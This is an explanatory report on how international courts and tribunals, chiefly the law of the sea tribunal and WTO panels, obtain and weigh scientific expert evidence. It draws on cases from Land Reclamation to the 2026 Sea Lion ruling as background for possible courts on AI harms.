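# How International Courts Have Handled Technically Complex Disputes, and What That Means for Courts on AI Harms

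## What are these courts, and what makes a case technically complex?

International courts and tribunals are bodies that states set up by treaty to settle disputes, or to try people, under international law. Nearly all their judges are lawyers, but many of their cases depend on technical questions, such as whether a chemical harms the people who eat it, who fired a shell, or what a confiscated mine would have earned. Specialists often disagree about the answers, and the judges have to choose between their views without the training to redo the work. Several proposals would put international judges in the same position over AI harm, meaning the injury that building or using an artificial intelligence system causes to people, property, states or the public.

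The difficulty became common only recently. Swinehart (2017), in *Reliability of Expert Evidence in International Disputes*, traced the use of experts back to the Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States, the usual starting date for modern international arbitration. More than 300 tribunals sat between then and the First World War, but few relied on experts except in boundary disputes. In a dispute of the 1790s over the St. Croix River, the proceedings stopped twice while surveyors and astronomers finished their work, and the ruling came ten days after their final map. The League of Nations' court sought expert testimony in only one dispute in eighteen years. Reliance on experts rose steeply only in the four decades before Swinehart wrote, and Swinehart argues that judges' methods have not kept up. According to the paper, most courts never ask whether an expert's evidence meets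 even a minimum threshold of reliability, and readers of the judgments often cannot tell what part the experts played.

### The four forums

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, was set up under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty on shipping, fishing, seabed mining and marine pollution. The convention came into force on 16 November 1994, and the United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* show 172 parties, the latest being Cambodia in February 2026. Under the *Statute of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea*, those parties elect 21 judges for nine-year terms. The judges must have recognized competence in the law of the sea, and no seat is reserved for a scientist.

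Most cases at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) are between states. Under the *Settlement of Disputes* part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state may choose ITLOS, the International Court of Justice (the UN's main court) or one of two forms of arbitration. Two states that have not accepted the same procedure go to arbitration. ITLOS explains in *The Tribunal* that, unless the parties agree otherwise, its jurisdiction is mandatory for the release of detained ships and crews and for provisional measures while the parties are forming an arbitral tribunal. Provisional measures are binding interim orders that protect rights or prevent harm until judges decide the case. A coastal state can refuse to litigate its decisions about catch limits in its exclusive economic zone, so some of the most scientific questions under the convention may never reach a judge.

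ITLOS judgments are final and binding on the parties, and they can award money. In May 2026 a special chamber awarded the Marshall Islands compensation from Equatorial Guinea over the detention of the tanker *Heroic Idun* and its crew, according to ITLOS's *President Heidar Reports to the Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (2026). Companies can appear in one part of the tribunal, the eleven-judge Seabed Disputes Chamber. There, a mining company can sue the International Seabed Authority, which administers minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters. No company did so until 5 June 2026, when Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining each filed a case. On 18 July the chamber unanimously ordered the authority to respect due process in its inquiry and in the procedure for extending the Nauru company's exploration contract, according to the text published in Transnational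 Dispute Management's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026). Courts in every state party must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest court, but they have no such duty for the tribunal's other decisions.

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), only member governments can bring complaints, and only against other member governments. A company has to persuade its government to bring a case. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a panel of three people, or five if both sides agree, hears the case. Panelists are typically trade officials, trade lawyers or academics. If they find that a measure breaks the trade agreements, they recommend that the government bring it into line. The panel's report becomes binding once the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt it.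 Adoption is almost automatic, because only an appeal or a consensus against the report can stop it. If the losing government does not comply, the winner can get permission to suspend trade concessions, which usually means raising tariffs.

The appeal stage is the weak point because the Appellate Body should have seven members and has none. On 24 November 2026, a proposal from 132 governments to start filling the seats failed for the 102nd time, with the United States opposed, as the WTO reported in *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A losing government can therefore make an "appeal into the void", which keeps the panel's ruling from becoming binding because nobody can hear the appeal.

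The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals, not states or companies, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression under the Rome Statute of 1998. A member state or the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the prosecutor, who can also open an investigation without a referral if pre-trial judges permit it. Only the prosecutor can bring charges. Member states elect eighteen judges with backgrounds in criminal or international law; three hear a trial and five hear an appeal. The judges can impose up to 30 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases, and can order a convicted person to pay reparations to victims. The court has no police force and depends on states to make arrests.

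Investment arbitration has no standing court. A foreign investor, usually a company, brings a claim directly against the state where it invested, relying on a treaty, a contract or a national law in which that state agreed to arbitrate. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) administers many of these cases. It is a World Bank institution created by a 1965 convention, and more than 150 states have joined. Typically each side names one arbitrator and a third presides. The convention lists law, commerce, industry and finance as relevant fields of competence, a broader range than in the other three forums, but it leaves out science. The arbitrators' decision, called the award, is nearly always about money. Losing parties cannot appeal an ICSID award, though they can seek its annulment on narrow grounds. Every member state must enforce the sum awarded like a final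 judgment of its own courts.

| Forum | Main treaty | Who can bring a case against whom | Who decides | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITLOS | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982 | State against state; on seabed mining, also companies and the Seabed Authority | 21 elected judges, or a smaller chamber | Binding judgments, compensation, provisional measures, release of ships |
| WTO panels | Agreement Establishing the WTO, 1994 | Member government against member government | Three panelists, sometimes five | A recommendation to change the measure; later, permission for the winner to suspend concessions |
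| International Criminal Court | Rome Statute, 1998 | Prosecutor against an individual | Three trial judges, five on appeal | Prison, fines, reparations |
| Investment arbitration | ICSID Convention, 1965, and many investment treaties | Foreign investor against host state | Usually three arbitrators | An award of money |

### Cause, risk and value

A case is technically complex here when its result depends on a fact that judges cannot establish without specialist knowledge. A long and legally intricate case may involve no such fact. Such facts fall into three groups, each with a different kind of evidence.

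Some disputes are about what caused a harm and who is responsible for it. In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. To decide liability, the World Court relied on experts of its own choosing, as Swinehart notes, who mainly worked out whether lookouts on the Albanian coast would have seen somebody laying the mines. The court never established who had laid them, but it concluded that Albania must have known and held it responsible. The cause of the damage was clear, but the link to a government rested on an inference about what people on shore could see.

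Risk is harder to judge because the harm may not have occurred and may never occur. Caroline Foster's *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* (2011) covers several such disputes, including the WTO case over the European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The panel had no injured consumer before it, only studies of what hormone residues might do to people who ate the meat. The European authorities wanted to act before any harm appeared.

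Valuation can also make a case technically complex. After the First World War, a Belgian-German tribunal had to value a factory that Germany had expropriated, in a case brought by an insurance fund for glassworks. According to Swinehart, the tribunal asked experts what the factory would cost to build, what its current value would have been, and what profits it might have earned. These questions can produce very different sums, so choosing among them is partly a legal decision, though it looks like accounting. A single case can raise more than one kind of technical question. In the Corfu Channel case, the World Court turned to experts again to set the compensation.

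### How expertise reaches the judges

A *party-appointed expert* is a specialist whom one side chooses and pays to give evidence for it, and whom the other side can cross-examine. This produces the familiar "battle of the experts." *The Expert in the International Adjudicative Process*, by Boisson de Chazournes, Ruiz Fabri and colleagues, introduces papers by judges, lawyers and experts on how this works in practice. One contributor, Geoffrey Senogles, a professional expert witness, warned that without constraints the experts become entrenched and focus on discrediting each other.

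Judges, panelists or arbitrators can instead choose a specialist themselves. This *court-appointed expert* reports to them, and the parties may comment on the report. WTO panels have an explicit right to consult experts and can request a written report from a group of them. The danger is that the judges let the expert decide the case as well as answer the technical question. Mohamed Bennouna, then a judge at the World Court, argued in the same collection that court-appointed experts add little and that courts should use them cautiously.

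A *sitting expert*, or assessor, sits with the judges and joins their deliberations but has no vote. Under the law of the sea convention, a court or tribunal can select two or more such experts in any dispute involving scientific or technical matters, either at a party's request or on its own initiative, after consulting the parties. The parties have no chance to correct what a sitting expert tells the judges in private.

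That objection is stronger against the *informal expert*, a specialist whom judges consult privately without telling the parties what was said. Lawyers sometimes call them phantom experts. Boisson de Chazournes and colleagues used questionnaires and interviews with judges, practitioners and experts, and found broad consensus that this practice needs reform.

Finally, a scientist may join a party's legal team and address the judges as counsel. The scientist then presents the science as advocacy, and nobody can cross-examine them. The World Court criticized this practice for those reasons in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

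### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

If studies leave it uncertain whether hormone-treated beef is dangerous, the outcome of a dispute over it depends in large part on three legal rules that are easy to confuse.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if a fact is not proved. Normally, a party that asserts a fact must prove it. When the evidence is thin, this rule can decide the whole case, so Foster examined whether precaution could justify reversing it, requiring the side proposing a possibly harmful activity to show that it is safe. The burden is already reversed on some narrower points. At the WTO, once a complaining government has established a breach, panels presume that the breach harmed it, and the other government must rebut that presumption.

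The *standard of proof* is how sure judges must be before they treat a fact as proved. The Rome Statute requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction. None of the main treaties behind the other three forums sets a general standard, although investment tribunals commonly ask whether a fact is more likely than not to be true. Isabelle van Damme, another contributor to the 2018 collection, called the international rules on evidence, proof and review underdeveloped.

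The *standard of review* is how closely judges re-examine a technical judgment already made by a government. In the beef example, a panel could weigh the cancer studies afresh, accept whatever the regulator concluded, or, between these, ask whether the regulator had evidence and reasoned from it sensibly. WTO panels must make "an objective assessment of the facts", which rules out blind acceptance but otherwise leaves them wide discretion. The issue hardly arises at the International Criminal Court, where judges test a prosecutor's evidence rather than a regulator's decision.

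### Judging the judges

This report compares the forums on four tests. One is whether the judges engaged with the science, meaning that their reasons show which expert they believed and why. Swinehart proposes a useful checklist for this, which includes whether others in the field would use the expert's method and whether the expert stayed within its limits. Joan Donoghue, then a World Court judge, argued in 2018 that courts exist to settle legal disputes and can often do so without ruling on uncertain science. That seems right, so silence about the science should count against a court only where the result depended on the science.

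Another test is whether the experts were independent and open to challenge. Informal experts fail it, however good their advice. The answer is less clear for party-appointed experts because, as the barrister Kate Parlett argued in the same collection, the safeguards ultimately depend on the ethics of the parties, their lawyers and the experts.

The third is time, which should be measured separately for interim orders and judgments. The Seabed Disputes Chamber issued its interim order in the Nauru case about six weeks after the company filed. The *Heroic Idun* judgment came more than three years after the two states submitted their dispute. ITLOS's *Annual report of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea* (2026) dates that submission to 18 April 2023.

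The last test is whether the decision had a practical effect, because a legally binding ruling can still change nothing. Depending on the court, that effect might be a government withdrawing a trade measure, a state paying an award, or a suspect being in custody.

The evidence on these courts consists mostly of individual cases, interviews with participants, and counts of procedure, such as how often judges appointed experts or how many months they took. Counting appointed experts doesn't show whether the judges understood them. None of this evidence measures whether the judges got the facts right, because there is usually no known right answer to compare their decisions with. If the parties had agreed on the answer, they would not have needed to go to court, and some questions are hypothetical, such as how much an expropriated factory would have earned. Science sometimes settles a question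 after the judgment, and Foster proposed a new kind of reassessment proceeding for exceptional cases of that sort. The cases are also a skewed sample, because disputes that settle leave no ruling to examine. Luxembourg and Mexico settled their dispute over a detained dredger, the *Zheng He*, in March 2026, before ITLOS had decided who was right.

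## How does the law of the sea tribunal handle scientific uncertainty?

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has better legal tools for getting scientific advice than most international courts, but it has hardly used them in thirty years. When the science in a case is uncertain, its judges have usually told the two governments to study the problem together, or relied on what neither side disputes. Sometimes they have ordered restraint, or left a question undecided, because of the uncertainty. Whether they were avoiding the scientific question depends on the case, and mostly on whether someone else was in a position to answer it.

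### The experts it could call

Article 82 of the tribunal's Rules allows the judges to commission an opinion from court-appointed experts. The judges must first hear the parties, and must define the subject of the opinion. Article 289 of the convention provides a more unusual power, which allows experts to sit with the judges. These experts should preferably come from standing lists in four fields. According to the United Nations' *Settlement of disputes mechanism*, the fields are fisheries, protection of the marine environment, marine scientific research, and navigation. No list is devoted to seabed geology, the science that matters most in disputes over the outer continental shelf.

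In a 2018 speech in Iceland, Jin-Hyun Paik, then the tribunal's president, compared its power to appoint experts with its power to have experts sit with the judges. He argued in *Disputes involving scientific and technical matters and ITLOS* that a court-appointed expert may well have finished before the judges start deliberating, which is when they are likely to need help most. A sitting expert is present for the deliberations, but the judges may rely on that expert too heavily and end up handing part of the decision to someone whom no state elected.

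By August 2018 the tribunal had used neither power. It appears not to have used either since, though it came close in a boundary case that ended in 2023. According to Paik, it had instead consulted informal experts on narrow technical points "on a few occasions". Paik had little objection to this as long as the points were minor. Still, it is odd that the judges have taken advice the parties cannot see, when another procedure would let the parties read and answer it.

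Most of the science reaches the tribunal through the parties. Rao and Gautier, cited by Paik, counted 13 of 23 contentious cases in which parties had called witnesses, experts or both, with 23 experts in all. Some of those 13 cases may have involved witnesses but no experts. Paik thought cross-examination and questions from the bench were useful but limited, since the judges often end up with two narrow, contradictory opinions and no good way to choose between them.

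Intergovernmental organizations can also file information. Environmental groups have had less success. In 2010 the Seabed Disputes Chamber rejected a joint request from Greenpeace and the World Wide Fund for Nature to take part in advisory proceedings. The tribunal posted their statement on its website but did not include it in the case file.

### Telling the parties to find out

The tribunal's early environmental cases reached it as requests for provisional measures, while the parties were still forming an arbitral tribunal to hear the main dispute. To order such measures, the judges must find that the arbitrators would appear, at first sight (*prima facie*), to have jurisdiction, that the matter is urgent, and that without an order there is a risk of irreparable harm to a party's rights or serious harm to the marine environment. They do not have to decide who is right about the science,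 which would be hard to do well in the few weeks they have to rule.

In the 1999 Southern Bluefin Tuna cases, the tribunal ordered measures to protect a fish stock even though it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. Japan was running an experimental fishing programme, which it defended as a way of learning whether the badly depleted stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand thought the extra catch endangered it. To avert further deterioration of the stock, the tribunal held the three countries to the last catch limits they had agreed and told them to resume negotiations. The order lasted only about a year, because a separate arbitration panel then decided that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order, and no court ever ruled on the state of the stock.

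In the MOX Plant case of 2001, Ireland wanted Britain to suspend its authorization of a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. The judges saw no urgency that justified a suspension in the short time before the arbitrators took over. They ordered the two disputing governments themselves to consult, monitor the plant's risks or effects, and devise measures against pollution. The case then stalled over whether it belonged before the European Union's own court, and Ireland eventually dropped it, so no international tribunal decided how the plant affected the Irish Sea.

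The Land Reclamation case, two years later, went much better. Singapore was filling in the sea at both ends of the Straits of Johor, the narrow channel between it and Malaysia. Malaysia complained of changed currents, erosion and damage to fisheries, but Singapore denied any significant harm. In September 2003 Malaysia asked ITLOS to halt the works while the arbitrators were being chosen.

The judges did not halt Singapore's reclamation works. In their order of 8 October 2003, they reasoned that harm to the marine environment "cannot be excluded", and that prudence and caution required the two governments to exchange information and assess the risks. They told the governments to set up a group of independent experts, which would have at most a year to determine the effects of the reclamation and propose remedies. The group also had to report early on Area D, a contested patch off the island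 of Pulau Tekong. In the meantime, Singapore was not to carry on the works in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment, and it had to take the experts' reports into account.

Each government nominated two experts. The group had a Danish hydraulics institute, DHI, model the straits, and delivered its final report in November 2004, a few weeks late. The report listed 57 effects. Forty appeared in the computer model but would probably be too small to measure in the water, and the experts thought mitigation could reduce or remove the other 17. These findings made it hard for either government to say that the works were harmless or disastrous.

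On 26 April 2005 the two governments signed a settlement based on the experts' recommendations. Singapore agreed to change the final shoreline of Area D and to compensate Malaysian fishermen, and Malaysia gave up its claims. That September the arbitrators issued the agreed terms as an award.

Lawyers often cite this outcome as a triumph of cooperation, and it was one. But the judges found that cooperation had been lacking before the case began, so goodwill alone can't explain it. The order gave the parties an independent expert group with a defined question and a deadline, limited what Singapore could do in the meantime, and left an arbitration to follow if the talks failed. The orders in the tuna and MOX cases created no such group. It also helped that engineers could fix the problem, since a shoreline can be moved a little and experts can work out by how much.

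### Relying on science that nobody contests

A second way to handle scientific uncertainty is to accept what the parties agree on. The tribunal did this in March 2012, when it decided its first maritime boundary case, between Bangladesh and Myanmar. Its reasoning depends on an unusual piece of treaty law.

A coastal state has rights over the seabed out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, whatever the geology. To claim more, it must show that its land mass continues under the water beyond that distance. Under article 76 of the convention, it starts from the foot of the continental slope, normally the point where the gradient at the base changes most. It can draw its outer edge up to 60 nautical miles beyond the foot, or as far as the point where the sedimentary rock is at least 1 per cent as thick as the distance back to the foot. A point 100 kilometres from the foot, for example, needs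 a kilometre of rock. Further limits apply to the total distance. A specialist body, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, examines each state's data and makes recommendations, and limits that the state sets on that basis are final. Judges can divide an overlap between two neighbours only if both have rights there.

The tribunal drew the boundary in the Bay of Bengal even though the commission had not yet made recommendations to either country. Thick sedimentary rock covers practically the whole floor of the bay, both governments had relied on it in their submissions, and neither contested the science. The judges also thought the real disagreement was about law, although each side made scientific arguments. They added that they would have hesitated to draw a line if there had been "significant uncertainty" about whether the continental margin extended that far.

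One weakness in this is that seabed beyond every state's limits belongs to the "common heritage of mankind", so two neighbours who accept each other's claims may be agreeing to share something that isn't theirs. The World Court drew a boundary between Somalia and Kenya in 2021 after noting that neither questioned the other's claim. Its president, Joan Donoghue, objected that the court had little evidence of the outer shelf's existence or shape. *Recent Development of the Jurisprudence Concerning the Delimitation of the Continental Shelf* (Tanaka, 2023) discusses her objection alongside a similar one from Judge Robinson, and raises the possibility that the court should have applied the "significant uncertainty" test.

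The objection is weaker when the agreed science has already been reviewed elsewhere. In May 2024 the tribunal gave an advisory opinion on climate change, at the request of a group of small island states. It relied for the facts on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research and whose summaries governments approve line by line. Most of the states and organizations taking part treated these reports as authoritative. The judges found that greenhouse gas emissions warm and acidify the ocean, and that they therefore fit the convention's definition of marine pollution, which covers substances or energy that people put into the sea with harmful or likely harmful effects. They advised that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution, and that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't excuse them. The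 finding about emissions is probably the most consequential scientific finding the tribunal has made, and the judges made it without appointing an expert. They could do so because the panel had spent more than three decades producing the consensus they relied on, and few disputes have anything comparable.

### When the parties disagree: Mauritius and the Maldives

Mauritius and the Maldives asked a special chamber of the tribunal to draw their maritime boundary in the Indian Ocean, north of the Chagos Archipelago. Mauritius claimed an outer continental shelf that overlapped with that of the Maldives, and its claim rested on a single point at the foot of the continental slope. Mauritius had to show that its land mass continued under the water to that point. It proposed three routes, the last of them only at the hearing.

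In ITLOS's *Delimitation Mauritius/Maldives* (2023), the chamber rejected the first of the three routes Mauritius proposed for its continental shelf claim on legal grounds. The route ran through seabed within 200 miles of the Maldives that Mauritius accepted as Maldivian, and a state can't base a claim on another's uncontested shelf. The other two routes crossed a long depression called the Chagos Trough, one by way of a group of seamounts and the other over what Mauritius called an "elevated saddle". The Maldives replied that there was no saddle, only flat ocean floor nearly 5,000 metres down. It also said that Mauritius lacked the depth soundings it needed around the seamounts and that satellite estimates could not replace them. Mauritius answered that the gaps were in places that did not matter and that both countries had used satellite data.

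A marine geologist could have helped with this question, and in August 2022 the chamber asked both governments whether it should obtain an expert opinion under article 82. Mauritius supported the idea. The Maldives opposed it, arguing that Mauritius had produced nothing for an expert to comment on and that an expert's report would relieve Mauritius of its burden of proof. Mauritius said that each side would still have to prove its claim and that the Maldives could comment on any report. The Maldives' concern about the burden of proof was reasonable to the extent that an expert might have gathered new data for a party that had failed to do so, but an expert who only assessed what was already in the file would not have shifted the burden.

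The chamber decided that an expert opinion "would not be appropriate" in the circumstances, without further explanation. It then held that, given the parties' fundamental disagreement on the science, there was significant uncertainty about both routes, and it declined to draw any boundary beyond 200 miles. This reasoning comes close to treating disagreement between the parties as scientific uncertainty. Two governments can disagree about a matter on which most geologists would agree, and a government that wants to stop a court from ruling has an incentive to keep disagreeing. An independent expert can help a court determine whether the science is uncertain or only the parties disagree.

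Judge Tomas Heidar, a member of the chamber, disagreed with it on this point. In *Delimitation Mauritius/Maldives (Declaration Heidar)*, Heidar (2023) supported the "significant uncertainty" test but thought an expert opinion would have been appropriate. In a passage quoted by Tanaka, Heidar wrote that it would have strengthened the scientific basis for the chamber's conclusions on the two routes. The chamber's president was Paik, who had spoken in Iceland about the value of these powers. In a separate declaration, Paik (2023) listed considerations for deciding whether to call experts, including the exact nature of the parties' disagreement, the commission's own role in assessing the science, and the risk that the commission would later reach a different view.

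The best defence of the outcome is that it avoided two risks. If the judges had found for Mauritius and the commission had then found against it, two bodies under the same convention would have contradicted each other about the same piece of seabed. The chamber also wanted to avoid giving away part of the common heritage by mistake. It addressed the worry that states might accept each other's claims too readily, saying that the Maldives would have had to demonstrate its own outer shelf even though Mauritius accepted it.

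But deferring to the commission makes sense only if the commission can act. Its rules prevented it from considering either submission, because neither government had consented to its considering the other's. The chamber acknowledged this impasse and encouraged both governments to consent.

### Arbitrators who did appoint experts

The law of the sea does not require this much reticence. Arbitrators under the same convention have appointed experts in a dispute between Guyana and Suriname and, on a larger scale, in the South China Sea arbitration between the Philippines and China.

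China refused to take part in the South China Sea case, so nobody cross-examined the Philippines' experts. The arbitrators appointed their own specialists. Grant Boyes, a hydrographer, helped with charts and survey data. Gurpreet Singhota, a ship's captain, reviewed how Chinese vessels had manoeuvred around Philippine ones near Scarborough Shoal in 2012. Three coral reef scientists, Sebastian Ferse, Peter Mumby and Selina Ward, assessed what China's island-building had done to seven reefs. The arbitrators sent the specialists' opinions to both governments for comment.

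The arbitrators relied on these opinions in their award of July 2016. They drew on Singhota's analysis in finding that the Chinese ships had created a serious risk of collision and broken the international rules on avoiding collisions. On the reefs, they considered statements by Chinese officials and scientists that the damage was limited, but preferred the account of their own experts, which broadly supported the Philippines' evidence, and found severe and lasting harm. A reader can see from the award whom the arbitrators believed and why, which isn't possible with the ruling on the seamounts off Chagos.

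Four of the five arbitrators were serving or former ITLOS judges, so the tribunal's not appointing experts can't be because its judges dislike the practice. A more likely reason is that most of its environmental disputes have arrived as requests for urgent interim orders, whereas the arbitrators had more than three years. That doesn't explain the case between Mauritius and the Maldives, where the chamber was giving a final judgment and had time to write to the parties about an expert.

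### The rulings of 2026

None of the tribunal's best-known rulings in 2026 depended on technical evidence, although they concerned deep-sea mining and offshore oil.

Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, brought the Seabed Disputes Chamber its first contentious cases. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) gives the background. In April 2025 the United States moved to license mining in international waters under its own law, and The Metals Company soon announced plans to use that route through an American subsidiary. The Seabed Authority's council then asked its Legal and Technical Commission to look into possible breaches by contractors.

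The companies complained about how the Authority ran the inquiry. According to ITLOS's *Case concerning an inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Nauru company wanted the inquiry suspended and said that the Authority had not explained its basis, criteria or evidence. Over two days of hearings in July, the judges heard from lawyers and Nauru's vice-president, but no experts. In their due-process order of 18 July, the judges assumed that the inquiry would continue and required the Authority to clarify or provide information about its procedures. The chamber made a unanimous order in the Tonga company's case the same day. Nothing the Nauru company asked for depended on what mining does to the ocean floor, so it would be unfair to criticize the judges for not discussing it. The hard scientific cases will come if the Authority starts approving commercial mining and somebody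 challenges an approval.

The November ruling is harder to judge. Sea Lion is an oilfield about 220 kilometres north of the Falkland Islands, which Britain governs and Argentina claims as the Malvinas. In October Argentina asked the tribunal to stop new drilling and production infrastructure, and to bar new licences, until an arbitral tribunal could form. Both sides argued that they faced harm. Argentina relied partly on the duty to protect the marine environment. Britain told the judges that a halt could cost the islands billions of pounds and would be catastrophic for the companies, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General's introductory remarks to the International Tribunal* (2026). Britain filed three witness statements but no written response, and it asked the tribunal to withhold one figure in the statements from the public as commercially sensitive, according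 to ITLOS's *Case concerning hydrocarbon exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026).

None of this evidence affected the result, because the judges found no prima facie jurisdiction and refused the request by 18 votes to 3 on 28 November. MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026) reports their reasoning on each claim. To rule on the rights of the coastal state, the judges would have had to decide which state that was, and the convention does not cover sovereignty over land. They applied the same reasoning to Argentina's claims about unilateral exploitation and the environment. They also found that the duty to settle disputes peacefully and in good faith could not by itself give the tribunal jurisdiction.

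The fisheries adviser Francisco Blaha had expected Argentina to meet the jurisdiction requirement, which is usually easy to meet. Blaha (2026) explained in *ITLOS says no on Sea Lion* that the judges never considered urgency or irreparable harm because they did not find jurisdiction. He compared the case with one between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, in which a special chamber had jurisdiction because nobody disputed who owned either coast. That chamber weighed the harm, barred new drilling and let existing operations continue.

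Britain's commitments gave Argentina part of what it wanted. The tribunal recorded that drilling would not begin before 21 March 2027 or extraction before March 2028, and that Britain would grant no further licences while its licensing regime was suspended (Global Issues, *Tribunal rejects Argentina’s bid to halt oil drilling off Falkland Islands (Malvinas)*, 2026).

The ruling on the environmental claim is doubtful. The judges held that deciding which country must protect the sea around the islands would mean deciding who owns them. Yet the duty to protect the marine environment binds every state party, and Britain permits the drilling, whoever rightfully owns the islands. The South China Sea arbitrators relied on this view of the duty when they ruled on damage to reefs without deciding who owned them. The Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion* points to that arbitration, and to separate opinions by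 some of the ITLOS judges, as a guide to how Argentina might reframe its case before the new arbitrators. If they accept such an argument, they may have to assess the environmental risk, which ITLOS did not do.

### Avoidance, or good judgment?

Critics, including some judges, have long complained that international judges avoid science. In a speech, Paik acknowledged growing doubt about whether courts made up only of lawyers suit scientific disputes, but said the tribunal's methods had worked "without causing serious controversy". Paik also warned that the judges might soon face a case in which they could not avoid the scientific question. Less than five years later, such a case came before the special chamber over which Paik presided, but the chamber still avoided the question by not drawing the disputed boundary.

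Land Reclamation is a strong example for defenders of the cooperative method, but it seems to be better evidence for using experts than for staying out of the science. Malaysia and Singapore got an answer to the scientific question, both accepted it, and the works changed as a result. A judgment based on opposing experts might have done worse. But Land Reclamation is the only one of the three early interim cases in which the tribunal's order itself led to an agreed account of the facts, and that account came from independent experts whom the parties appointed on the judges' orders.

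Joan Donoghue argues that courts can often settle a dispute without ruling on uncertain science. Her argument applies to many of the remaining cases. It applies fully to the seabed mining orders, and also to Sea Lion if the judges were right about jurisdiction. It doesn't apply to the case between Mauritius and the Maldives, where the boundary beyond 200 miles depended on the shape of the seabed and no other body was free to examine it.

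In June 2026 Ghana and Togo asked for a special chamber to settle their boundary in the Gulf of Guinea. If either country claims seabed beyond 200 miles and the other disputes the geology, the judges will again have to choose between calling an expert and leaving the boundary unfinished.

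## How do World Trade Organization panels consult scientists?

WTO panels appoint scientific experts in nearly every dispute over food safety or animal and plant health, whereas judges at the law of the sea tribunal have hardly used their powers to do so. A panel sends written questions to several scientists, both governments comment on the answers, and then the panel, scientists and governments meet to discuss them. That part of the procedure works well. Panels have had more trouble finding scientists with no stake in the answer and making sure that the panel, not the scientists, decides the legal questions.

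### The rules

Under article 13 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, a panel in any kind of trade dispute can seek information and technical advice from any person or organization. If the source is in a member's territory, the panel must first inform that member's government. In a 1998 case about shrimp and sea turtles, the Appellate Body held that a panel can decide it needs no advice, or give no weight to the advice it gets. The WTO's digest of its case law also includes a later dispute over the labelling of sardines, in which the Appellate Body found nothing wrong with a panel's decision not to consult the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body.

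Article 13 also provides a more formal option, which lets a panel ask an expert review group for a written report on a scientific or technical question of fact raised by a party. Under Appendix 4 to the rules, the panel sets the group's terms of reference, and members must have professional standing in the field. Officials of the disputing governments cannot serve. Citizens of those countries can serve only if both governments agree, or if the panel cannot find the expertise anywhere else. Both governments comment on a draft, and the final report is advisory.

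A second rule applies to disputes under the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Each government may decide how much risk it will tolerate from imported pests, diseases and contaminants, but it must base its restrictions on a risk assessment and have sufficient scientific evidence for keeping them. Under article 11.2, a panel facing scientific or technical issues "should seek advice from experts" and must consult the parties when choosing them. Marceau and Hawkins (2012), in *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement*, treat that "should" as an obligation. They found that, up to 2012, panels had appointed experts in every SPS dispute except one, over American restrictions on Chinese poultry.

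Other trade agreements have their own expert bodies. Under one of them, a panel can ask the Permanent Group of Experts, five specialists in subsidies, whether a subsidy is prohibited, and must accept the answer without modification. By 2012 no panel had asked. Marceau and Hawkins presume that the duty to accept the answer discouraged panels from asking, which seems likely, since panels readily consult experts when they are free to disagree.

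### An avocado dispute from start to finish

In 2015 Costa Rica began restricting fresh avocados from Mexico because of avocado sunblotch viroid, a tiny infectious strand of RNA that harms avocado trees. It worried in part that people would plant the seeds of imported fruit, or throw them away where they might sprout, and that infected trees would then spread the disease. Mexico answered that the trade had gone on for more than 20 years and, by its count, had brought some 687 million seeds into Costa Rica, with no reported case of the disease in its fruit.

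The panel raised the question of consulting experts at its first organizational meeting, in July 2019, and again in September, after receiving both governments' opening submissions. Mexico had no objection. It considered the dispute fundamentally scientific and thought impartial views would help because the governments' factual claims contradicted each other. Costa Rica called the matter highly legal and saw no issue that needed an expert. According to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2022*, the panel decided on 18 October to consult scientists because the facts involved technical issues on which its three members lacked expertise.

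Article 11.2 encourages trade panels to consult experts, so the panel had an easier choice than the law of the sea chamber that declined to call an expert in the case between Mauritius and the Maldives. But the panel also asked the more useful question of whether its own members could assess the evidence without help.

Next, the panel had to find experts. Its procedure, published in an addendum to its report, the WTO's *Costa Rica* (2022), let it ask international organizations and the two governments for suggestions. The names came mainly from the secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention, the treaty under which countries set plant health standards. Neither government could contact the candidates about the dispute. Each candidate had to declare any financial, professional or family interests, any active role in campaigning organizations, and any published opinions on the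 issues. The governments saw these declarations and could raise "compelling objections".

Marceau and Hawkins write that panels generally make the final choice of experts and have appointed some despite objections. In the early dispute over hormones in beef, however, each party could name one expert, and the panel picked the rest from an international organization's list.

The panel then wrote its questions, including some that the governments had suggested, and told the experts to answer only those they knew enough about. The experts could read the governments' submissions in confidence and ask, through the panel, for more information. Both governments commented in writing on the answers. Before the meeting, each expert received the other experts' answers and the governments' comments.

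Because of the pandemic, the panel postponed the meeting from June 2020 to December and held it online over two days. Under the procedure, each expert could make an opening statement, and the governments put their questions through the panel. The panelists could then ask their own questions and let the experts question one another. The secretariat prepared a transcript, which the experts and the governments could check.

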